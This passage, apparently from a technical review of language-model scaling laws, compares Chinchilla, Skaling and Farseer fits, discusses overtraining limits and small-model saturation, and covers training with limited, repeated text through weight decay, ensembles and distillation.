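The term with a is the old size penalty, and the term with b is the old text penalty. For a fixed ratio M, the bracket is constant, so L − E falls as a power of compute, which is a straight line with slope −η on a log-log graph. Changing the ratio moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The measured losses followed this pattern for ratios from 20 to 640, with nearly parallel lines, but deviated from it at a ratio of 5.

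For a harder test, the team fitted the law to five small runs. Four were models of up to 411 million parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the 11-million-parameter model trained at 320 tokens per parameter. The team then used the fitted law to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (M = 640, m = 32). That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined, and the prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss.

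This result is good for planning a training run but less useful for locating a floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model like that has a loss of about 2.2 nats, and the last doubling of its training text lowered the loss by only 0.026 nats. An error of 0.7% is about 0.016 nats, so two formulas with noticeably different floors could both have passed the test. The law also failed in many cases when the team trained models on filtered English web text and measured their loss on computer code, though it worked for German.

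Each of the parallel lines describes a family of models that grow along with their text. Sardana and colleagues found similar lines for ratios from 20 to 500 and concluded that loss falls at similar rates for each additional FLOP, whether or not a model is overtrained. This doesn't mean that extra text keeps its value for a model of fixed size, which crosses from one line to the next as it sees more text. Substituting C = 6N²M into the formula turns the size term into a/(6N²)^η, which no longer contains M. This is the same A/N^α as before, so the law that fits the parallel lines also implies a floor on loss set by the model's size.

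Sardana and colleagues tested much higher ratios of tokens to parameters. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, without repeating any of it. They trained the 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens. None of the larger models went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the one with 2.5 billion parameters stopped at 500. In every case, loss and errors on a broad set of test questions were still falling at the end.

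The team took the continued fall in loss as evidence against a critical model size, which it understood to mean that a model below about 30% of the optimal size can never match the optimal one. De Vries had mostly made a weaker claim. Loss would also keep falling if it were approaching a floor, so the better test is the size of a small model relative to the compute-optimal model it matches. By the corrected law, a model with 150 million parameters trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter should equal a compute-optimal model five times its size, a share of 20%. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the share should be about 27%. These runs went below 30% and nothing dramatic happened there, but they did not get close to 15%, the formula's own limit, so they cannot show whether that limit is real.

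### How far the fitted floor moves

The same experiments give a more direct reason to doubt the exact height of the floor. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own results several times. They began with only the runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and then added longer and longer ones. The coefficients changed a great deal. The last two columns below follow from the coefficients that each team published:

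| Fit | α | β | E | Floor for 8 billion parameters (nats) | Smallest share of the optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 15% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 10% |
| Sardana and colleagues, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.2% |
| The same, up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 1% |
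| The same, up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1% |
| The same, all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 2.0 | 4% |

The fit to the shortest runs is hardly believable, because its irreducible loss of 0.17 nats would mean that an ideal predictor typically gives the next token a probability of 84%. Including longer runs raises the estimated irreducible loss and shrinks the predicted benefit of more text. For an 8-billion-parameter model going from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens, the fit to the shortest runs predicts an improvement of about 0.40 nats and the fit to all runs predicts 0.19, so anyone who had planned a long run from the shortest ones would have expected about twice the gain.

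Sardana and colleagues concluded that models keep learning in very long training, but more slowly than scaling laws predict. None of their fitted curves, including the one fitted to all 47 runs, matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. They suspected that the formula is too rigid to describe very small and larger models at once.

The agreement between 1.99 and 2.0 in the table is mostly luck, because the two teams used different text and losses on different text are not comparable. The last column is safer to compare because it depends only on the exponents. Its estimates run from 4% to 15%, excluding the fits that omit long runs, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained forever could match a compute-optimal model of anywhere from 55 billion to 180 billion parameters. Statistical error within a single fit explains very little of this range. Moving either of Besiroglu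 and colleagues' exponents by one standard error keeps the share between 13% and 16%.

The reliability of a scaling-law fit depends heavily on the choice of runs. If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, model size and the amount of text always grow together, and a fit can hardly separate their effects on loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that reliable extrapolation requires runs at many different ratios. It reviewed 24 published designs and found that some used only one ratio.

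Developers have trained models beyond the range that these experiments covered. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 base models (models before any post-training). The median for ordinary models was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. At least half of the models in the middle group were therefore trained on more tokens per parameter than any model above 150 million parameters that Sardana and colleagues tested.

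Most newer controlled runs use small models. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) compares a 238-million-parameter model after 12.5 billion and after 100 billion training tokens, or about 50 and 420 tokens per parameter. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell from 14.65 to 12.15, so the loss fell by 0.187 nats. The corrected Chinchilla law, which was fitted to other text, predicts a drop of 0.225. Two points can't establish a trend, but they fit the pattern of actual gains being somewhat smaller than forecast.

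The same experiment included a looped model, which runs text through some of its layers repeatedly and so needs only 135.5 million parameters. Its loss was 0.014 nats higher than the ordinary model's after the shorter training and 0.033 nats higher after the longer. A more elaborate looped design had slightly lower loss than the ordinary model after the shorter training and slightly higher loss after the longer. These results weakly suggest that a shortage of parameters hurts more when text is plentiful, though the designs differ in more than their number of parameters. A formula that adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited text cannot represent this effect, because it gives the same gap between two models however much text they both see.

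Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) reached the highest ratios of tokens to parameters in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained models with 4 million to 75 million parameters on 8 billion to 128 billion tokens, which is up to 32,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. This parameter count excludes embeddings, which make up a large part of such a small model, so the usual count would give a lower ratio. Models of every size did better with more text, with no sign of a ratio at which extra text stops helping. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of more text, because the team kept the number of training steps constant and used larger batches for larger amounts of text, and batch size also affects loss.

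### Small models that got worse

In the Pythia family of research models, the smaller models got worse late in training. Pythia's creators trained every size on 300 billion tokens and published many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, along with the finished models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of these checkpoints and found that for models of up to 410 million parameters it reached a minimum and then rose.

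The damage was easy to see in test results. These are the best and the final checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, science questions | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

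Researchers call this rise in loss saturation. It differs from approaching a floor, since a model near its floor still improves slowly. It also isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because Godey and colleagues measured the rise on samples from the same collection that the models had trained on.

They also fitted a scaling law to the larger Pythia models and extended it down to the small ones. On average, the final checkpoints of the small models did 8% worse than the law predicted, and even the best checkpoints did about 4% worse. Some shortfall at the best checkpoint is natural, because the learning rate had not finished decaying, and the end of the decay usually brings further improvement. They took E and the text penalty from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, whose coefficients were faulty, but the error matters little here. At 300 billion tokens, the two add up to 1.94 nats with the old values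 and 1.95 with the corrected ones.

Godey and colleagues attributed the rise in loss to the models' last layer. This layer takes a list of numbers that summarises the text so far and turns it into a score for each of roughly 50,000 possible next tokens. If the list is too short, the layer can't produce all the score patterns that real text requires. The team tested this by narrowing the last layer of larger, trained models. Performance got noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the size of the rest of the model. In the small Pythia models, the last layer also changed abruptly at around the time the loss rose, as a few directions came to dominate the others.

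A narrow last layer plausibly explains why a small model's loss has a high floor. It explains less clearly why a model would get worse after improving, and the abrupt change could come from some other fault.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training their own copy of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They changed one part of the design, making the two main components of each layer work one after the other instead of side by side. Under the same training conditions, the copy's loss did not rise and its last layer did not collapse. In another run, with less text and much smaller batches, the last layer gradually collapsed but the loss still did not rise, so a collapsed last layer isn't enough to make the loss rise. The team suspects Pythia's side-by-side design and also noticed unusually large weights in the original model's last layer, but did not establish the cause.

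The ratio of text to model size cannot fully explain why some models get worse, either. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model got worse before reaching 750 tokens per parameter, and the 160-million-parameter one before reaching 1,900. Sardana and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model, which had a different design and was trained on different text, was still improving at 10,000.

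## Why scaling formulas lose accuracy far from the optimum

When Sardana and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to longer and longer runs, its coefficients kept changing and the predicted benefit of extra text shrank. This may be because the formula has the wrong shape, or because the fitted runs contain too little information to separate the effect of model size from the effect of text. Either problem can go unnoticed in predictions close to the fitted runs but cause large errors at much higher ratios of text to parameters.

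### Size and text interact

In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. Differentiating L with respect to D gives −βB/D^(β+1), which contains no N, so differentiating again with respect to N gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = 0.

This mixed derivative measures how the benefit of more training text changes as the model grows. It is zero for every formula that adds a term depending only on model size to a term depending only on the amount of text.

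Videau and colleagues checked this against 404 training runs from the Farseer project (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Predictable Scale*). They estimated the derivative at each run by fitting a curved surface to the losses of neighbouring runs. It was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. Over most of the grid, therefore, increasing model size and training text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate improvements, and a large model gains more from extra text than a small one does.

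Their Skaling law allows for this with one extra exponent, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. For any k between 0 and 1 the mixed derivative is negative, as in the data. The idea of an outer exponent goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 formula was

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

where N_c and D_c are constants. The outer exponent α_D, about 0.1 in their fit, does the job of k. But it also appears inside the brackets, so the three exponents cannot vary freely, and there is no irreducible loss. Skaling keeps Kaplan's outer exponent and Chinchilla's separate α, β and E. (Adding a product term such as G/(N^μ D^ν) to Chinchilla's formula works less well. G would have to be negative to match the data, and the formula could then predict that a larger model trained on little text does worse than a smaller one.)

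Videau and colleagues fitted the law to the Farseer runs and to 134 runs of their own, which they call SK-Grid. They found k = 0.41 for Farseer and 0.31 for SK-Grid. With the SK-Grid coefficients, the law predicts that going from 10 billion to 100 billion training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.23 nats for a 200-million-parameter model and 0.36 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same runs, gives 0.29 nats for both. It overestimates the benefit of long training for small models, an error in the same direction as the one Sardana and colleagues saw.

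The new formula also changes the estimate of how far overtraining can go. Two models have the same loss under Skaling whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so k drops out of the earlier calculation, and the smallest model that can match a compute-optimal one is still (1 + α/β)^(−1/α) of its size. But the fitted exponents differ, which raises this share from 6% with the Chinchilla formula to 15% with Skaling on the Farseer runs, and from 11% to 35% on SK-Grid. By the SK-Grid figures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained forever could match a compute-optimal model of at most 23 billion parameters under Skaling, while under the Chinchilla formula the limit is 71 billion, about three times as many. Neither limit is secure, because none of the runs came near the point where loss stops falling.

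### Errors on runs left out of the fit

Li and colleagues had already proposed a more flexible formula, also called Farseer:

L(N, D) = F(N) + B(N)/D^β(N).

In this formula, each model size has its own floor F, text coefficient B and text exponent β. Each of these varies with N as exp(aN^c + b), with its own a, b and c, so there are nine numbers to fit, compared with five for Chinchilla and six for Skaling.

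Videau and colleagues compared all three formulas on runs they had left out of the fit. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss:

| Runs to predict | Farseer runs: Chinchilla | Farseer runs: Farseer | Farseer runs: Skaling | SK-Grid: Chinchilla | SK-Grid: Farseer | SK-Grid: Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
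| Larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Both (far extrapolation) | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

These percentages look small because most of the loss is irreducible. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.97 nats for the Chinchilla model, of which only 0.156 is reducible. An error of 1% in the total is 0.02 nats, or 13% of the reducible part. The reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls roughly as C^(−0.18), where C is training compute, so a model whose loss is 1% higher than forecast performs as if it had been trained with half the compute. The same percentage error matters more at larger scale, because less of the loss is reducible. For a run of 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, the law predicts only 0.042 nats of reducible loss, and an error of 1% is equivalent to a factor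 of eight in compute. For Llama 3 8B, an error of 1% is almost two-thirds of all the improvement that more training text could still bring.

Skaling is clearly better in the first three rows. In the last row, Skaling's error is a seventh of Chinchilla's on SK-Grid but only slightly lower on the Farseer runs. These far tests are also small, with seven runs on one grid and three on the other.

Fitting the formulas a second way helps to explain the difference. E is hard to estimate because the other coefficients can shift to make up for a wrong value. Videau and colleagues therefore also fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels out, and worked out E afterwards. On the Farseer runs, this cut the Chinchilla formula's far error from 2.46% to 0.79%, which is lower than Skaling's under either method. On SK-Grid, the error fell only from 5.17% to 3.67%. So a badly estimated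 E accounted for most of the Chinchilla formula's far error on the Farseer runs, while the formula's shape seems to be the main fault on SK-Grid.

The fitting method matters for the Farseer formula too. Li and colleagues reported that its average error was 0.50% on six runs beyond their fitted range, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Its error on the largest of these runs, a model with 25.1 billion parameters, was 0.47%. Videau and colleagues got an error of 2.43% with Farseer on a similar set of runs, and could not do significantly better with the original fitting procedure. A formula with nine adjustable numbers may be hard to fit reliably.

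The Chinchilla formula also makes errors at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. In another test, Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas to runs on the Farseer grid that used little compute, then predicted the results of the 112 runs that used the most. Chinchilla's average error was largest, at 3.5%, for models with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, which is close to the optimum. It was 1.9% for models with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter and 1.5% for undertrained models. An additive formula can be inaccurate near the optimum because it leaves out the extra benefit of increasing model size and training text together. Skaling's error stayed below 0.9% in all three groups.

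The strength of the interaction varies between sets of runs. Videau and colleagues found k = 0.77 on the original Chinchilla runs and values between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of runs on computer code. On these runs, Skaling was about as accurate as the Chinchilla formula or moderately better. They suspect that part of the variation comes from how each team set the learning rate and batch size.

A good fit is also weak evidence for a formula's estimate of the irreducible loss, E, because formulas that fit the same runs almost equally well can give very different values. On the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula gives an E of 0.45, while Skaling gives 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from the lower value that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly, because a lower k and a higher E bend the curve in much the same way over the range they tested. Similarly, *Scaling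 Laws for Code* (2025) reports that on 117 runs, the Farseer formula had an average error of 0.82% and an irreducible loss of zero, while the Chinchilla formula had an error of 1.03% and an irreducible loss of about 0.2.

### Disagreement about the optimal ratio

Raising the sum of the two penalties to a power does not move its minimum, so the balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β also holds under Skaling. From it, the optimal number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as

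D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

The ratio rises with compute if α is larger than β, falls if α is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. A small difference between the fitted exponents therefore has a large effect on the ratio at large compute budgets.

When fitted to the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula recommends a ratio of tokens to parameters that rises slowly with compute, as C^0.03, while Skaling recommends a ratio that falls, as C^(−0.11). At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main grid, the Chinchilla formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and Skaling recommends between 20 and 40. The two recommendations therefore differ by a factor of 10 to 20, although Videau and colleagues describe the disagreement as 100-fold at frontier compute. At the fitted rates, it would reach 100-fold only above about 10^30 FLOP.

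Their estimates of the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, taken directly from the slopes of the loss surface without any of the formulas, also fall with compute. On SK-Grid, however, the relative sizes of the Skaling exponents are reversed and the ratio rises. Li and colleagues, using the Farseer formula on their own runs, also concluded that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. They pointed out that this matches how developers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but this is weak support because developers have good reasons to overtrain models they expect many people to use.

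Liu and Gore (2026) give a third answer in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the exponents do not depend on the details of the data. They attribute the text penalty's D^(−1/3) decline to the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. In their account, the size penalty has two parts, one inversely proportional to the network's width and the other to its depth. Since the number of parameters grows with width squared times depth, the size penalty falls as N^(−1/3) if the network keeps its proportions as it grows. With both exponents at one-third, the optimal ratio is the same at every budget. This form fits both the Chinchilla and Farseer runs well.

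Different formulas fitted to the Farseer runs give a falling, a rising or a constant optimal ratio. Liu and Gore expect their additive form to hold only for large, well-trained models, and they left out runs with very little text. If they are right, the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured should matter less as models grow. This is still a hypothesis, and most models in these fits had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

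### When every run has the same ratio

Even a correct formula can give wrong forecasts if the runs are badly chosen. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues analyse the problem in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Suppose a team trains every model at the same ratio M, so that D = MN. The Chinchilla formula becomes

L = A/N^α + B/(MN)^β + E.

If α and β are equal, the first two terms merge:

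L = (A + B/M^α)/N^α + E.

The runs determine the value of the whole bracket, but not A and B separately. Any pair with the same bracket fits equally well.

For example, suppose α = β = 0.35 and every training run uses M = 20 tokens per parameter. A law with A = 400 and B = 1,000 then predicts the same loss at every model size as one with A = 600 and B = 430. But the two laws give different forecasts for an 8-billion-parameter model trained at 2,000 tokens per parameter. The extra text lowers the loss, compared with training at 20, by 0.10 nats under the first law and 0.04 under the second. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter could not show which forecast is right.

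In practice the exponents usually differ slightly, so the runs contain a little information about A and B. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the imbalance between what the runs determine well and what they determine badly grows as 1/(α−β)². The exponents are 0.06 apart in the 2022 Chinchilla paper but only 0.018 apart after correction, which makes the imbalance about eleven times larger. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are equal, runs at a single ratio cannot separate A and B at all.

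To test how the choice of training runs affects a scaling law's predictions, Kricheli and colleagues trained roughly 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five text collections. A narrow design used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. A varied design combined 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of text, which gave ratios up to about 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and compared the predictions on the same held-out runs. The laws fitted to the narrow design matched their own runs more closely, but those fitted to the varied design predicted the held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and cut the average error by about a third. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the optimal model size grows as C^0.36, where C is training compute, and the varied design implied C^0.68, a wider gap than the one between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's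 exponents.

The 97.3% figure comes from 1,500 comparisons that are far from independent, because they reuse the same training runs with different random starts for the fitting program. The models were also tiny, and the narrow design covered only ratios well below the Chinchilla optimum. In a smaller experiment at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the varied design did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When Kricheli and colleagues reanalysed ten public collections of runs, varied selections beat narrow ones of the same size only about half the time. The algebra holds at any size, but it is still unclear how much a varied design helps in practice at larger scales.

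They also checked published work, where 24 of 206 candidate papers fitted a law in both model size and amount of training text and described their runs well enough to assess. A design passed if its ratios were spread widely enough that the worst-determined combination of A and B was at most about ten times less certain than the best-determined one. Eleven designs passed and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Most of the failures were mild, since nine of the other ten missed the target by less than a factor of four. Sardana and colleagues' design passed. Gadre and colleagues' five small runs narrowly pass when the test counts each ratio once, but narrowly fail when it weights the individual runs, most of which used the same ratio.

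Failing the test matters most when a team applies its scaling law to ratios outside the range it tried. Kricheli and colleagues cite a 2024 design by Hu and colleagues, who trained models at ratios from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and concluded that the ratio should be 192. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate law either, since the original Chinchilla runs pass easily but the published coefficients were wrong.

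As a remedy, Kricheli and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed number of runs evenly between two token-to-parameter ratios that are far apart, such as 20 and 400, and using the same wide range of model sizes at both. Ratios in between add little information about A and B, though a third ratio helps to check whether the formula has the right shape.

That check matters because widely spread runs can make a wrong formula less accurate. Videau and colleagues fitted formulas to only the low-compute edges of their grids, where small models see a lot of text and larger models see very little. This took about a tenth of the compute on the Farseer runs and a fifth on SK-Grid. Skaling lost little or no accuracy, with errors far from the optimum of 1.5% and 1.2%, while Chinchilla's errors rose to 9.8% and 14.6%. The interaction between model size and amount of text distorts an additive fit most at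 the edges, so a team that fits widely spread runs also needs a formula that allows for this interaction.

### The widest tests so far

Errors in a scaling law's forecasts grow with distance from the runs used to fit it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent adds error in proportion to the logarithm of that distance, and that having to estimate the irreducible loss adds more. If the exponent for compute is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation and 12% after a 77,000-fold one. Extrapolating from the largest run in the reconstructed Chinchilla data, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, to a run of 10^27 FLOP is roughly a 77,000-fold increase.

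Developers have tested forecasts at much larger amounts of compute, but not at ratios of tokens to parameters far from the optimum. The open-model project Marin published a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. The model had 25 billion parameters and saw 600 billion tokens, or 24 per parameter. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. By the corrected Chinchilla law, that error is only about 2% of the reducible loss for such a model, so the forecast was very good. Because Marin published it in advance, it could not adjust the method to fit the result.

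Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, predicted loss throughout a training run, not only at the end. Using models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they forecast the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% at every point. They extrapolated much less far than Marin did, to only about three times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

Neither forecast covers the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting loss when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes. Bu and colleagues' law applies to models that share one ratio, and Marin's largest run was close to the usual optimum. At a fixed ratio M, only the combined coefficient A + B/M^α matters, which even a badly designed set of runs can determine. A researcher can therefore forecast the loss of a larger compute-optimal model well without knowing how much a small model would gain from more text.

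Tests across token-to-parameter ratios cover a much narrower range. Gadre and colleagues extrapolated 300-fold in compute, but only from 320 to 640 tokens per parameter. Videau and colleagues held out the three largest amounts of text for each model size (the "more text" row of the table above), which extended the test to about three to four times the largest amount they had fitted. Only Sardana and colleagues' refits span a wide range, from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and over that range the forecast from short runs was too optimistic.

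A test across a 300-fold increase in compute covers two and a half orders of magnitude, about half the distance from the Chinchilla runs to 10^27 FLOP. For overtraining, the successful tests cover well under one order of magnitude in the ratio of tokens to parameters. Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model was trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter, which is 125 times the highest ratio at which Gadre and colleagues made predictions and 8 times the highest that Sardana and colleagues measured.

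## Spending more compute when the text is limited

The forecasts so far assume that a developer can always find more text. If the text is fixed, the developer can still lower the loss by repeating it, enlarging the model or training several models. In experiments, each of these helps only up to a limit, which depends heavily on the training method.

### How repeated text loses value

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of repeating training text, using more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Some were trained for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes through the whole training text. Repeating the text a few times did very little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens for one epoch.

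To describe this, they kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens processed with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × r* × (1 − e^(−r/r*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and r* sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. They estimated r* at about 15. At that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and 100 epochs are worth just under the ceiling of 16. They used a similar formula for models with more parameters than the text can support.

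Under this formula, every repetition increases D′, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise. In the experiments, the measured loss sometimes rose, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues left this rise out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, could prevent it.

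### Stronger weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a model when text is fixed and compute is unlimited, and showed how much regularisation can help. Their main experiments trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, which by the Chinchilla rule is enough for a model with 10 million parameters.

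With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. Too many epochs caused overfitting, even though the loss on the training text kept falling. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even though the team chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each. The lowest loss the team reached this way was 3.75 nats.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then keeps a large value only if the text keeps pushing it there. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best values here were far higher:

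| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models always had lower loss. The largest had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. The settings had to be tuned together at each size, because when the team used the smallest model's weight decay at every size, loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. Strong weight decay also makes loss fall slowly at first and then quickly near the end of training, so a developer who judged the setting halfway through could easily reject it.

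Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the four results, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43.

Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the parameters roughly halves the gap between the loss and its limit of 3.43 nats. Under the Chinchilla law, doubling them removes only about a fifth of the part of the loss that depends on model size. But the gains also run out sooner. By this fit, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 nats of the limit, so a much larger model trained the same way would hardly be better.

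### Several models instead of one

Kim and colleagues used ensembles to get a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They trained several models of the same size separately, each with different random starting values and a different order of text, and averaged the scores the models gave to each possible next token. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each got below the limit, and the estimated loss with an unlimited number of them was 3.34.

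The best settings for a single model differed from the best settings for a member of an ensemble. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the estimated limit to 3.27, even though each member overfitted more. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single model learns to use only some of the useful patterns in the text, and separately trained models learn to use different ones. Consistent with this, when the team trained ten models jointly as a single system, they beat one model by only 0.02 nats.

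Finally, increasing both the number of models and their size gave an estimated limit of 3.17 nats. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 2.4% at a loss of 3.75 and 4.2% at a loss of 3.17.

| Method | Limit or best loss (nats) | Equivalent increase in text, at the limit | Equivalent increase in text, best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | – | 1 |
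| One model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, tuned | 3.27 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last two columns show how many times as much text the usual settings would need to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues also trained models with the usual settings on up to 1.6 billion tokens, so even the 5.17-fold figure, which corresponds to about 1 billion tokens, is within the range they measured. The 3.75-fold gain came from an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which by a rough count took almost 50 times as much compute to train as the best model with the usual settings.

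An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. To avoid this, the team distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into one. They had the eight models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on nine parts generated text to one part real text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained directly. Distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

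The method worked even with a single teacher. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44. The real text was essential, since a student trained only on text generated by the teacher had a loss of 4.07.

The improvements carried over to test scores. On three sets of simple questions, the best ensemble scored about 9% better than the best model with the usual weight decay. The team also continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, against 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the ensemble's members also used smaller batches, which alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the 4 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help in this setting.

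### What a limit fitted to four sizes can establish

The single-model limit of 3.43 comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to four data points, which leaves almost no room to check its shape. For example, the curve 0.082/N^0.8 + 3.395 stays within 0.01 nats of Kim and colleagues' fit at all four sizes, which is about as much as a single model's loss varies with the random seed, yet its limit is 0.035 nats lower. The team repeated the fit with different seeds and the limit moved by at most 0.02, but this only measures the effect of random variation between runs, not whether the formula is right. The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers against 24 for the 600-million-parameter model, so the four points may not belong on one curve.

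The estimate of 3.17 relies on two rounds of extrapolation. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the results from ensembles of up to five members and calculated its limit. They then fitted a second curve to the four limits. A third extrapolation, across four amounts of text, suggests that the fivefold saving in text would persist with larger collections. However, the largest amount tested was 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 9,000 times as many. The team recommends treating the limits as rough estimates.

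Their main conclusions depend less on these fits. With tuned weight decay, loss no longer rose over the range they tested, and eight small models reached a measured loss of 3.32, well below both estimates of the lowest loss one large model could achieve. But tests at four model sizes are not enough to predict how a model a thousand times larger would behave, including whether it would start to generalise differently, which is one hypothesis.

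### Scaling laws in which loss can rise

Most developers will not tune every setting at every size, so they need to know when repetition becomes harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a separate cost for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × r × N/U.

D counts every token processed, including repeats, so repeated text reduces the text penalty as much as new text does. The last term is the loss added by repetition, which grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per distinct token. With the usual weight decay, P is about 0.023, so each repetition adds about 0.023 nats to the loss of a model with as many parameters as distinct tokens. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' results, but it also increases loss when no text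 is repeated.

On 81 runs with repeated text, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four adjustable constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty for repetition grows as r^1.7, so each repetition adds a larger penalty than the one before.

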